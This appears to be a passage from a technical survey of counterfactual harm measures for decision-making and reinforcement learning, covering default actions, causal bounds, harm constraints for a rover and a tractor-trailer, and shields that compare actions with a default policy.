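If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had given them, but few people would call this harm. Under both definitions, it isn't harm if the default is that Bob gets no clubs. If Bob has paid for the clubs and Alice is the shop assistant, the default is that he gets them, so withholding them harms him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. This harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

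Richens and colleagues then add a complication in which Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, unaware of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Eve's robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than the utility of being robbed. But then Alice has also harmed Bob, because giving him a club would have prevented the robbery. Default actions avoid this problem because each person has a separate default. Beckers and colleagues allow the default utility to vary with the circumstances, but this does not solve the problem, because Alice and Eve act in the same circumstances. The default utility would also have to depend on whose action is being judged. A default action is therefore the more natural choice for a system that is responsible only for its own actions.

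### Choosing the default

When harm is measured against a default action, the default itself never counts as harmful, which is a weakness. If the rover's default were to drive fast, crashes from driving fast would not count as harm. If the default were even more reckless and crashed whenever the grip was below 0.2, driving fast would have no harm and an expected benefit of 0.15. A limit on harm would then permit the behaviour that the designer wanted to prevent. If the default were instead to stay in the depot, it would never lead to a crash, so every crash would count as harm and the measure would equal the ordinary crash rate.

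Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues say it depends on the question being asked. For the effect of a drug, the default is no treatment or a placebo. For whether a doctor was negligent, it is standard clinical practice. For a passer-by with no duty of care, it is doing nothing. Different defaults can give different answers about the same event. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient dies of a rare allergy to the drug, the drug caused harm compared with no treatment, but the doctor caused none compared with standard practice. Richens and colleagues also consider taking the largest harm over all possible defaults, but reject this because it gives the wrong answer in their examples.

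Beckers and colleagues base the default utility on what the person is entitled to or used to, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about it. In one of their examples, the choice of default determines which treatment is better. Medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but kills with a small probability $p$. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of $p$, so surgery is better. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of $0.5\,p$, so the medication is better. They also suggest using a range of defaults instead of a single value, so that outcomes below the range are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes within it are neither.

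For a vehicle, Vaskov and colleagues make the most concrete proposal, a cautious default policy such as full braking. The designer can measure how often this policy fails.

### What data can show

Even with an agreed default, nobody can observe both what the action led to and what the default would have led to in the same situation. Suppose an action causes damage with probability $p$ and the default with probability $q$, both measured in randomised trials. Let $H$ be the probability that the action causes damage where the default would not, and $r$ the probability that both would cause damage. Then

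$$p=H+r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad H=p-r.$$

The trials reveal $p$ and $q$ but not $r$. It can't exceed $p$ or $q$. The probability that at least one of the two would cause damage is $p+q-r$, which can't exceed 1, so $r$ is at least $p+q-1$, and it can't be negative. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of $r$ into $H=p-r$ gives

$$\max(0,\,p-q)\;\le\;H\;\le\;\min(p,\,1-q).$$

For both treatments in the earlier example, $p$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.5, so the harm is between 0 and 0.2. The true harm is 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other, but this difference cannot be detected from death rates alone, however large the trial. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.3, the action has no effect on average but may still harm up to 30% of those affected. *What's the Harm?* (2022) therefore argues that a change with zero average effect cannot count as harmless.

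The bounds are more useful when the default is reliable, because the gap between them is the smaller of $p$ and $q$ when $p+q$ is at most 1. The fast rover crashes in 5% of trips and the slow one in 1%, so the harm of driving fast is between 4% and 5% under any causal model.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If the action never prevents damage that the default would have caused, then $r=q$ and the harm is exactly $p-q$. This assumption holds for the rover, since ice that makes a slow rover crash also makes a fast one crash. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) uses a "no-prevention" assumption of this kind. Assuming instead that the two outcomes are independent gives a harm of $p(1-q)$. This is 0.1 for both treatments, which is correct for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, where the true harm is zero.

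Measuring more about each case is safer. Kuroki and *What's the Harm?* both use background characteristics to tighten the bounds. Suppose a blood test could identify the robust patients. None of them die if untreated or given treatment 1, but treatment 2 kills 20% of them. The other patients all die if untreated, so no treatment can leave them worse off. Applying the bounds to each group and averaging gives a harm of exactly 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. A rover's designer could likewise tighten the bounds with a better sensor for the ice.

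Records from ordinary use can also help bound the harm. Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000) derived the best possible bounds from trials and such records together, and *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates them. Suppose doctors recognise patients who are allergic to treatment 2, leave them untreated and treat everyone else. Then 10% of all patients die, compared with 20% in a trial where everyone is treated. So at least 10% of patients survive under the doctors' choices but would die if treated. Anyone the treatment would harm appears in the records as either treated and dead or untreated and alive. No treated patients died, and 10% of all patients survived untreated, so the harm is also at most 10%.

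*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of which variables influence which can rule out further possibilities. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves exact formulas for the best bounds with any number of discrete actions and outcomes. These formulas would suit a rover with several speeds and several grades of damage.

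If the bounds remain wide, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the harm. The agent then never accepts more harm than its weight $\lambda$ allows, but it may reject harmless actions. It would assign both treatments a harm of 0.2 and miss the difference between them that the measure was meant to capture.

In a simulator, the designer can run the action and the default with the same noise and measure the harm directly. The result depends on what the simulator assumes the noise represents. One simulator might treat grip as a property of the road, as in the rover example, while another draws it separately for each speed. Both would produce crash rates of 5% for driving fast and 1% for driving slowly, but the expected harm of driving fast would be 4% in the first and 4.95% in the second.

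## How has harm been used as a constraint in reinforcement learning?

Vaskov and colleagues extended counterfactual harm from single decisions, such as choosing a treatment, to control over many steps. They believe this is the first use of counterfactual reasoning in constrained reinforcement learning. They began with a problem in Lagrangian methods, where the penalty weight keeps rising indefinitely if some violations are unavoidable.

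### When no policy can meet the limit

Suppose one trip in ten starts on the worst ice, 3 metres from an obstacle at 5 metres per second. The best response on those trips is full braking, which still ends in a crash at 2.7 metres per second. If violations are measured by impact speed, even a policy that is perfect on the other nine trips has an average violation of 0.27. With a limit of zero and a step size of 1, every update raises the weight by at least 0.27. After 15,000 updates, the number in Vaskov and colleagues' experiments, the weight is above 4,000. By then the reward hardly affects training, and the weight magnifies every random difference in impact speed.

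Stooke and colleagues point out that the standard update is integral control, a correction that adds up all past errors. If an error never goes away, the correction keeps growing forever. The terms they add to the update do not solve this, because the integral term remains.

In theory, giving each state its own weight confines the problem to states where every policy exceeds the limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that the weight goes to infinity in those states. But a neural network has to produce the weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that it can wrongly penalise safe states close to a hazard. A weight that keeps growing in one state could therefore make the rover too cautious in nearby states.

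The usual workaround is to start every training episode in a state from which the agent can stay safe, such as a standstill. Vaskov and colleagues object that the agent then rarely visits the edge of the viability kernel and may behave dangerously when it gets there. In some environments, outside forces can also push the agent out of the kernel wherever it starts.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses two objectives. In states where the agent can still stay safe, the policy maximises reward under a strict constraint. In all other states, it minimises the size of future violations. The method needs no default policy, but it has to learn in which states the agent can still stay safe, and if it misclassifies a state, it applies the wrong objective there.

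### Three ways to compare with the default

Vaskov and colleagues compare the learner with a default policy $\mu$, such as full braking. In the formulas below, $[x]_+$ means the larger of $x$ and zero. Their first constraint replaces the limit of zero with the default policy's own average violation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t g(s_t)\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big[\max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t g(s_t)\big]_+\Big].$$

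The default policy always meets this limit, so the problem has a solution. In the example, the limit rises from zero to 0.27. But the learner can use up this allowance anywhere. Suppose the learner discovers that there is room to steer round the obstacle after all. It can then crash at full speed on 5% of all trips, in places where braking would have been safe, and still meet the limit.

The second constraint makes the comparison in every state the agent visits:

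$$C(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t}g(s_\tau)\Big]-\Big[\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t}g(s_\tau)\big]\Big]_+,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t C(s_t)\Big]\le0.$$

This is a clipped version of the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average difference an action makes in given circumstances. Good steering on the ice no longer offsets a crash elsewhere. The clipping keeps the constraint from being too strict. If braking would stop the rover with 2 metres to spare, the learner only has to miss the obstacle, not stay 2 metres away from it.

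However, $C$ still averages over the noise. Suppose an obstacle slides left or right with equal probability. Braking leads to a crash if the obstacle slides left, and the learner's swerve leads to a crash if it slides right. If each crash counts as 1, then $C=0.5-0.5=0$, even though half the time the swerve causes a crash that braking would have avoided.

The third constraint uses counterfactual harm, which Vaskov and colleagues adapt from Richens and colleagues:

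$$H(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigg[\Big[\max_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t}g(s_\tau)-\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\big[\max_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\tau-t}g(\tilde s_\tau)\big]\Big]_+\Big]_+\bigg],\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t H(s_t)\Big]=0.$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the path the default policy would have taken from $s_t$, given the noise inferred from what actually happened. With the outer clipping, the swerve has a harm of 0.5. The comparison covers all future steps, because an agent may take several steps to leave the viability kernel.

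The harm attributed to an action is also smaller when there is less chance to prevent damage. Suppose a rover on the worst ice keeps going at 5 metres per second instead of braking. Ignoring the discount, its harm is 5 if the obstacle is 5 metres away, since braking would have prevented the crash. At 3 metres the harm is 2.3, and at 1 metre it is 0.6.

The default policy causes no harm compared with itself, so this constraint also has a solution. The weight can still rise, because a policy that explores at random will almost always cause a little harm. The standard update can never lower the weight, because harm is never negative. The weight should rise more slowly as the learner improves, but a designer who wants it to fall again has to tolerate a small amount of harm.

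### Replaying the default policy

To train under the harm constraint, Vaskov and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. The learner drives for 24 steps in each of several thousand parallel simulations, and the program records what happens.
2. From every recorded state, the program runs the default policy for $N$ steps with the same noise.
3. It estimates the default policy's worst violation from this replay, and does the same for the learner from the recorded trip. The clipped difference is the harm.
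4. It works backwards through the trip to find the largest harm still to come from each state, and trains the harm critic to predict it.
5. It updates the policy to increase reward and reduce harm.

In the rover experiment, $N$ was 5 and each step lasted half a second, so a replay covered 2.5 seconds. A rover at 5 metres per second needs 1.7 seconds to stop on the worst ice, so the replay would include the whole stop. For longer manoeuvres, the program relies on a learned estimate $V^\mu$ of the default policy's worst future violation. It combines the two by working backwards from the end of the replay, where it sets $\hat V=V^\mu$:

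$$\hat V(\tilde s_\tau)=\max\Big\{g(\tilde s_\tau),\;\gamma\big(\lambda\,\hat V(\tilde s_{\tau+1})+(1-\lambda)\,V^\mu(\tilde s_{\tau+1})\big)\Big\}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to the replay with this trip's noise and less to what happens on average. Suppose a two-step replay starts where $g=-3$, passes through a state where $g=-1$ and ends where $V^\mu=2$. On average the default policy would only just escape from the middle state, so $V^\mu=0$ there. With $\gamma=0.9$, the middle state gets $\hat V=1.8$. With $\lambda=0.8$, the first state gets $0.9\times(0.8\times1.8+0.2\times0)$, or about 1.3. With $\lambda=0$ it would get 0, and the program would attribute to the learner damage that braking could not have prevented on this particular ice.

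The harm critic $V_H$ learns from a similar formula:

$$\hat V_H(s_t)=\max\Big\{H(s_t),\;\gamma\big(\lambda\,\hat V_H(s_{t+1})+(1-\lambda)\,V_H(s_{t+1})\big)\Big\}.$$

(The published version has a minus sign before the last term, probably a misprint, since the matching formula for violations has a plus.)

The policy update uses proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The program subtracts $w(\hat V_H-V_H)$ from the action's score, where $\hat V_H$ is the harm the trip led to, $V_H$ is the harm the harm critic predicted, and $w$ is a weight. If the critic predicted a harm of 0.5, the trip led to a harm of 2, and $w$ is 10, the action loses 15 points. If the trip led to exactly the predicted harm, the action loses nothing.

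The clipped treatment effect can be computed without replay, because $V^\mu$ already contains the necessary average. Vaskov and colleagues prove that their estimate of the worst violation converges, but this does not show that the trained policy is safe, so evidence of safety has to come from experiments.

### Results for a rover and a tractor-trailer

In the first task, a rover had to drive along a U-shaped corridor and stop at a goal. Friction varied from trip to trip, and the rover received only a noisy reading of it. The default policy braked as hard as possible and steered towards the middle of the corridor. In the second task, a tractor had to park a trailer whose wheelbase it could not observe. Faster collisions counted as larger violations, and the default policy braked without changing the steering.

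The default policy could not handle 50% of the starting states in the rover task and 22% in the trailer task. The replays and extra critics added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer. Vaskov and colleagues tested each trained policy from 20,000 random starts. In the table, recall is the share of starts safe under the default policy that were also safe under the learner. Success is the share of those starts from which the learner reached the goal safely, and harm is the probability of causing any harm. One version of each constraint limits the size of violations or harm, and the other limits their probability.

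| Constraint | Rover: recall | Success | Harm | Trailer: recall | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of zero, safe starts only (size) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Limit of zero, safe starts only (probability) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Limit set by the default policy (size) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Limit set by the default policy (probability) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
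| Clipped treatment effect (size) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Clipped treatment effect (probability) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Counterfactual harm (size) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Counterfactual harm (probability) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

For the rover, limiting the probability of harm gave the best result on all three measures. Harm was 0.02 and success was 0.99, compared with 0.04 and 0.97 for the best constraint that didn't use a state-by-state comparison. For the trailer, limiting the size of harm worked best, with a success rate of 0.93 and a harm of 0.11. An ordinary limit of zero had the same recall, 0.94, even though training included only starts at a standstill, but the resulting policy had more severe collisions. Two methods from earlier research caused harm in 6% and 9% of rover trips and in 18% and 20%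 of trailer trips.

The first constraint's weakness also appeared in the trailer task, where the version that limited the size of violations met its limit but crashed from a fifth of the starts that braking would have handled safely.

However, the advantage of the harm constraint depends on choosing the right version. In the rover task, limiting the size of harm did slightly worse than limiting the probability of a crash to that of the default policy. In the trailer task, limiting the probability of harm did about as well as limiting the probability of a crash. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the second result to how they measured collisions. When a collision is unavoidable, the tractor has to brake at exactly the maximum to cause no harm, and a policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution rarely does. Even slightly weaker braking counts as harm. This explanation is plausible,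 but a designer would probably still have to try both versions to find out which suits a new task.

With 20,000 starts, the difference between 2% and 4% is too large to be chance in the tests. But the tables do not show how much results vary between training runs, so the order of methods with similar scores could change if someone repeated the training. Vaskov and colleagues used the same settings for all methods and tuned them for the group as a whole.

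The learner also stayed safe in some cases where the default policy did not. The discovery rate, which measures how often this happened, was 0.09 for the best trailer policy. Vaskov and colleagues say a default policy that also steered away from obstacles would lower this figure. They suspect that the harm constraint helps because it penalizes the learner only for actions that cause or worsen a violation, so the learner learns the viability kernel more accurately. They did not test this separately.

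These results depend on a simulator that gives the training program the exact noise. The tractor could not observe the trailer's wheelbase, but the program could use it in every replay. On a real vehicle, the designer would have to infer the noise from the recorded trip, and Vaskov and colleagues say that choosing a method for this is an active area of research. The default policies were hand-designed, and each task had only one agent. Vaskov and colleagues add that replays could take a lot of computation if the simulator is slow or the horizon is long.

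### A penalty on the harm rate

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem that a policy with the best average outcome can leave some individuals worse off. They use records of past decisions instead of a simulator. They cite Vaskov and colleagues among earlier work on risk but use a different method. In their opening example, four patients each need two treatments. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the average harm rate from one half to one quarter.

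For each state $x$, they define the harm rate of action $a$ as the probability that its outcome $Y(a)$ is worse than the outcome of a reference action $a'$. They then subtract a penalty from the outcome:

$$R(a)=Y(a)-\beta\,P\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big).$$

The method first estimates the harm rate for every recorded decision and adjusts the outcomes. It then applies fitted Q-iteration, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from stored data by repeated regression. (A second version of the penalty uses the expected size of the harm instead of its probability.)

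To calculate the harm rate, Li, Wu and Shi assume that the two outcomes follow a joint bell curve with a correlation $\rho$. Let $r$ and $r'$ be the mean outcomes of the action and the reference, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ their standard deviations. The harm rate is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r'-r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2-2\rho\,\sigma\sigma'}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$. The records show the means and standard deviations but not the correlation, and a great deal depends on it. Suppose the action has a mean outcome of 10, the reference has a mean of 9 and both standard deviations are 2. At a correlation of 0 the harm rate is 0.36, and at 0.9 it is 0.13. With $\beta=3$, the action scores 8.9 in the first case and 9.6 in the second. The reference action scores 9, because it harms nobody compared with itself, so the unobservable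 correlation decides which treatment the policy recommends. Without the assumption of a joint bell curve, the same means and standard deviations allow a harm rate anywhere from 0 to about 0.80.

Li, Wu and Shi recommend repeating the analysis with a range of correlations. They also prove two bounds. The first limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for the penalised objective, and it depends on the error in the estimated harm rates, the amount of data and the number of rounds of regression. The second limits the difference in total harm between those two policies, provided that few states have two actions that are almost equally good.

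Neither guarantee keeps harm below a chosen level, since the best policy for the penalised objective allows harm whenever the average gain is large enough. Both depend on estimated harm rates approaching the true ones as the data grow. If the assumed correlation is wrong, more data will not correct the resulting error. For any $\beta$, the best policy is also the best under some limit on total harm, but a designer who starts from a limit has to search for the right $\beta$.

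Another difference from Vaskov and colleagues' constraint is that this method measures harm only by the outcome of the current step. Accelerating towards a distant obstacle leaves a rover no worse off in that step, so the action's harm rate is zero. Once a crash is unavoidable, the reference action would also lead to a crash, so the harm rate may again be zero. The method therefore suits treatments with an outcome at each visit better than it suits driving.

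### What the HIV data show

Li, Wu and Shi tested the method in two simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 steps each. In both, its policy caused the least harm of the four compared and had the second-best outcomes. They then applied the method to synthetic records of 8,916 HIV patients, generated to resemble real ones, with monthly measurements over five years. The policy chose among four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. The table shows the estimated outcome, where higher is better, and the harm rate.

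| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Correlation 0: outcome | Harm rate | Correlation 0.5: outcome | Harm rate | Correlation 1: outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ignored | 6.06 | 0.268 | 6.06 | 0.268 | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 | 5.32 | 0.126 | 5.70 | 0.130 |
| 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 | 5.09 | 0.109 | 5.25 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 | 4.90 | 0.065 | 5.07 | 0.077 |

Li, Wu and Shi report that harm fell by about 70% for penalty weights above 3, though their table gives reductions of 58% to 76% for those weights. The penalty lowered the outcome by 6% to 19% across all settings. The treatments in the data did worse on both measures, with an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

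The harm rates are estimates from the formula, so they don't show how many patients a policy would actually harm. The policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 at every correlation, even though the formula depends on the correlation, and the main text gives no reason for this. The reductions at correlations of 0.5 and 1 are therefore uncertain.

### Limits on harm for a single decision

Other researchers assume the worst case instead of guessing the correlation, but their methods cover only one decision per person. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an upper bound on the fraction of people a policy harms. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) considers outcomes that are either good or bad, and aims to guarantee that the probability of the next person ending up worse off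 than without treatment is at most $\alpha$. The method tries to detect the people whom the treatment would harm and leaves them untreated. Treating people at random with probability $\alpha$ would also meet this limit, but few would benefit.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) ranks possible changes in treatment by their average gain divided by their worst-case expected harm. Suppose treating one group has an average gain of 0.3 and a worst-case expected harm of 0.1, while treating another has a gain of 0.2 and a harm of 0.02. The scores are 3 and 10, so the second group ranks first. Choosing changes in this order gets the most benefit from a fixed allowance for harm. This method would be harder to apply to a rover, because each action changes the states in which the rover makes later decisions.

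### Several vehicles

When there are several agents, comparing an action with a default policy also requires deciding which agent is responsible. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, train automated vehicles to merge from a ramp into traffic that includes human drivers. They point out that the vehicle at risk of a collision may not be the one that created the risk. They define a vehicle's responsibility as how much its action raises the risk of the worst outcomes above the risk under a safe reference policy, or zero if the action does not raise it. They estimate this with a generative model that predicts how other road users would respond to each action.

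During training, vehicles with more responsibility must reduce their risk more. The program scales the required reductions to what each policy can achieve in one small update, and checks that all vehicles can meet them together while staying within ordinary limits on expected cost. Like Vaskov and colleagues' constraint, this addresses the problem that a requirement no policy can meet would disrupt training. After training, the vehicles drive without the extra models.

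In simulated dense traffic, Teng and colleagues report a success rate 66% higher and a crash rate 56% lower than the best competing method on each metric. These figures do not isolate the effect of the responsibility measure, because they are for the complete system, which also learns how vehicles influence each other and rewards them for helping the team. The responsibility measure appears closer to the clipped treatment effect than to counterfactual harm, because it compares two levels of risk instead of two outcomes under the same noise. In the sliding-obstacle example, braking and swerving carry the same risk, so such a comparison would assign the swerve no responsibility.

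### Counterfactuals that only locate the constraint

Some methods simulate alternative actions without measuring harm. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to infer an unwritten constraint from a designer's recordings of an expert who obeys it. For example, if a skilled driver always takes the rover round a lawn, although crossing it would be faster, the lawn is probably off limits.

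Their method learns a model of the rover's motion from the recordings, then simulates what happens when the expert's actions are changed slightly at random. If a simulated path earns more reward than the expert's, including expected later reward, the method treats it as probably unsafe. A neural network then learns a constraint function from the expert's safe paths and these simulated unsafe ones, so no real vehicle has to break the rule. Zhang, Chou and Chiu prove that a path with more reward than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere if the expert is optimal and the motion model and reward estimates are exact. Real experts and learned models only approximate these conditions.

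In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe areas averaged 71% of the total area that the two cover, compared with 43% for the leading earlier method, which also had access to recordings that might contain violations. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the learned constraints had 35% to 97% fewer violations than that method's policies.

This method has no default policy, and its constraint treats avoidable and unavoidable violations alike. Vaskov and colleagues start from a known constraint function and ask who caused a violation. A designer could in principle learn $g$ from an expert and then use it in a harm constraint, but errors in the learned $g$ would carry over into every estimate of harm.

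## How could a harm constraint be built into a shield?

The harm constraint of Vaskov and colleagues affects the rover only through training, by changing which actions the learner prefers. Nothing checks an action before the rover carries it out. An ordinary shield would check each action first, but it doesn't account for whether the agent could have avoided the damage. Vaskov and colleagues write that they did not implement shields or hierarchical methods or compare their work with them, but that Appendix A of their extended version discusses how to integrate their constraints into both. They explain that training constraints are preferable in a simulator, where a crash does no real damage and a learner without a shield can explore more freely.

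The published definitions suggest three designs. A designer can train the learner under a harm constraint and place an ordinary shield over it, use harm as the shield's test, or penalize the learner for harm that the shield averted. All three are untested proposals, derived independently of that appendix, and the numbers in their examples are calculated, not measured.

### The closest published method

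Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, describe a shield called SAILR that already compares each action with a default policy $\mu$. It replaces the learner's action $a$ with the default's action if

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta.$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the probability of a violation, discounted for delay, if the agent takes $a$ now and follows the default afterwards, and $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the same probability if it follows the default from now on. The threshold $\eta$ therefore limits the risk that $a$ adds compared with the default, not the total risk.

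In a state where the default policy is certain to fail, no action can be riskier than following it, so the shield never intervenes and the learner can look for a better action. Wagener and colleagues contrast this with methods such as Recovery RL, which compare an action's absolute risk with a threshold and can be too cautious in such states. Their default policy needs to be safe only when it starts from an episode's initial states.

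The SAILR paper proves that, with exact estimates, the shielded agent's discounted probability of a violation is at most the default's plus $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Each accepted action adds at most $\eta$ to the risk, and the discounted sum of $\eta$ over all steps is $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of $\eta=0.001$ allows 0.1 of extra risk in total. A threshold of 0.01 allows 1, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the standard methods it was compared with.

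SAILR compares two average risks, so it is closer to the clipped treatment effect than to counterfactual harm. For example, an action that causes some crashes and prevents equally many others has zero extra risk.

### A harm constraint beneath an ordinary shield

The simplest way to combine the two is to leave the shield unchanged and train the learner under the harm constraint. The learner can take only the actions the shield allows, and the constraint influences which of those it prefers.

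Under an absolute shield with a correct model, the agent never breaks the rule, so it never causes harm by that measure and the constraint has no effect. The constraint matters when the shield leaves some risk. In the small windy grid, the shield with a 3% threshold lets the drone at 3A either fly north or hover. Suppose the default is to fly north until the drone reaches shelter. The default fails only if gusts come at both of the first two steps, which has a 0.25% probability. If the drone hovers once and then flies north, it fails if gusts come at two or more of the first three steps, which has a 0.725% probability. Every pattern of gusts that makes the default fail also makes hovering first fail, so the harm of hovering is the difference, 0.475%.

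The shield treats the two actions alike, but the harm constraint gives the learner an incentive to fly north. An ordinary limit of zero violations would too, but no policy can meet that limit from 3A, whereas some policy can meet a limit of zero harm.

The program should replay the default with the shield switched on, because the shield would also have corrected the default's actions. When a post-shield replaces the action the learner proposed, the program should either leave out any harm from that step or attribute it to the executed action. Otherwise it penalizes the learner for the shield's mistakes. A pre-shield avoids this problem because the learner makes the final choice.

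This design keeps the shield's full guarantee from the first step of training, because that guarantee does not depend on how the learner ranks actions. But the limit on harm holds at best on average, and only after training has succeeded.

### Harm as the shield's own test

A shield can instead apply the harm measure to each proposed action. Let $D_\xi(s,a)$ be the damage if the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ and follows the default from the next step on, where $\xi$ stands for all the noise still to come. Let $D_\xi(s,\mu)$ be the damage if it follows the default at once, with the same noise. The harm of the action is then

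$$h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[\big[D_\xi(s,a)-D_\xi(s,\mu)\big]_+\Big].$$

The shield accepts the action if $h(s,a)\le\eta$ and otherwise carries out the default policy's action. As in model predictive shielding, the comparison covers one action chosen by the learner followed by the default policy, because the shield will check each later action when the learner proposes it.

Vaskov and colleagues compute harm after a trip, when the simulator has recorded the noise. A shield has to decide before the noise occurs, so it can only use expected harm. One way to estimate it is by paired simulation:

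1. Draw a sequence of future noise that fits everything observed so far.
2. Simulate the proposed action followed by the default, using this noise.
3. Simulate the default from the current state, using the same noise.
4. Subtract the default's damage from the action's damage, and count a negative result as zero.
5. Repeat with new noise and average the results.

If damage is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, 29 pairs without any harm are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the harm is at most 10%. A limit of 1% requires 299 pairs, or about 3,000 simulated steps per decision if each simulation runs for five steps. The 95% confidence applies to each decision separately, so a shield that makes thousands of decisions will sometimes be wrong.

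*RESCUE* (2026) uses a similar technique on a large scale to judge whether alarms were worth acting on. It studies monitors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved checkpoints during simulated runs, then restarted from them and let the robot either continue or carry out a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 of these branches from 10,083 checkpoints, taken from 1,562 original runs, 262 of which failed. In tasks with corrupted sensor readings, each branch kept the corruption from the original run but also included small random changes to the arm's movements. About 13 branches per checkpoint is enough to compare monitors over thousands of cases but too few to establish a 10% limit on harm for a single decision. A shield would also have to finish its simulations before the robot's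 next movement.

A designer could instead train a harm critic in advance on paired simulations, so that the shield would need only one quick calculation per decision. The critic that Vaskov and colleagues train rates only states. A shield's critic would also need the action as an input, so that it could rate different proposals in the same state. But if this critic underestimates harm by up to $\delta$, the real threshold is $\eta+\delta$, and the designer has no general way to know $\delta$.

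### Braking or swerving

Suppose a rover on ice is heading for an obstacle. Braking, the default, leads to a crash with probability 0.2, and so does swerving. An ordinary shield with a risk threshold of 0.1 allows neither. A harm test allows braking, since the default does no harm compared with itself. Whether it also allows swerving depends on whether the two actions cause a crash in the same conditions.

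| When the actions fail | Probability that both would crash | Harm of swerving | Harm test with threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same patches of ice | 0.20 | 0 | allow |
| Independently | 0.04 | 0.16 | block |
| Never in the same conditions | 0 | 0.20 | block |

In the independent case, swerving crashes with probability 0.2 and braking would have been safe in 80% of those crashes, so the harm is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The harm can't exceed 0.2, because that is the total probability that swerving crashes. If the designer doesn't know how the failures are related, the shield has to use this upper bound and block the swerve.

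Paired simulation can distinguish these cases only if both runs use the same noise. With separate noise, crashes in the two runs are always independent, so the program would output 0.16 even if the same ice caused both crashes.

SAILR would allow the swerve in all three cases, because the swerve's extra risk over the default is $0.2-0.2=0$. In general, an action's harm is at least its extra risk and at most its total risk. So if all three tests use the same threshold and use the default for later steps, the harm test allows every action that the ordinary risk test allows, and SAILR allows every action that the harm test allows. SAILR's safety bound also applies to a shield with a harm test if harm is defined with the same discounted measure of violations.

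The stricter harm test doesn't make crashes rarer in this example. When the failures are independent, the rover crashes 20% of the time whether or not the shield blocks the swerve. Blocking it makes sense only if a crash the rover causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. A designer who cares only about the number of crashes should probably choose SAILR's rule, which is simpler and needs no causal model.

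### When the default cannot prevent the damage

If the default is safe from a state under all noise, $D_\xi(s,\mu)$ is zero and the harm of an action equals its expected damage, so the harm test is an ordinary risk test. With a threshold of zero and an exact, deterministic simulator, it makes the same decisions as model predictive shielding in these states and keeps the same guarantee.

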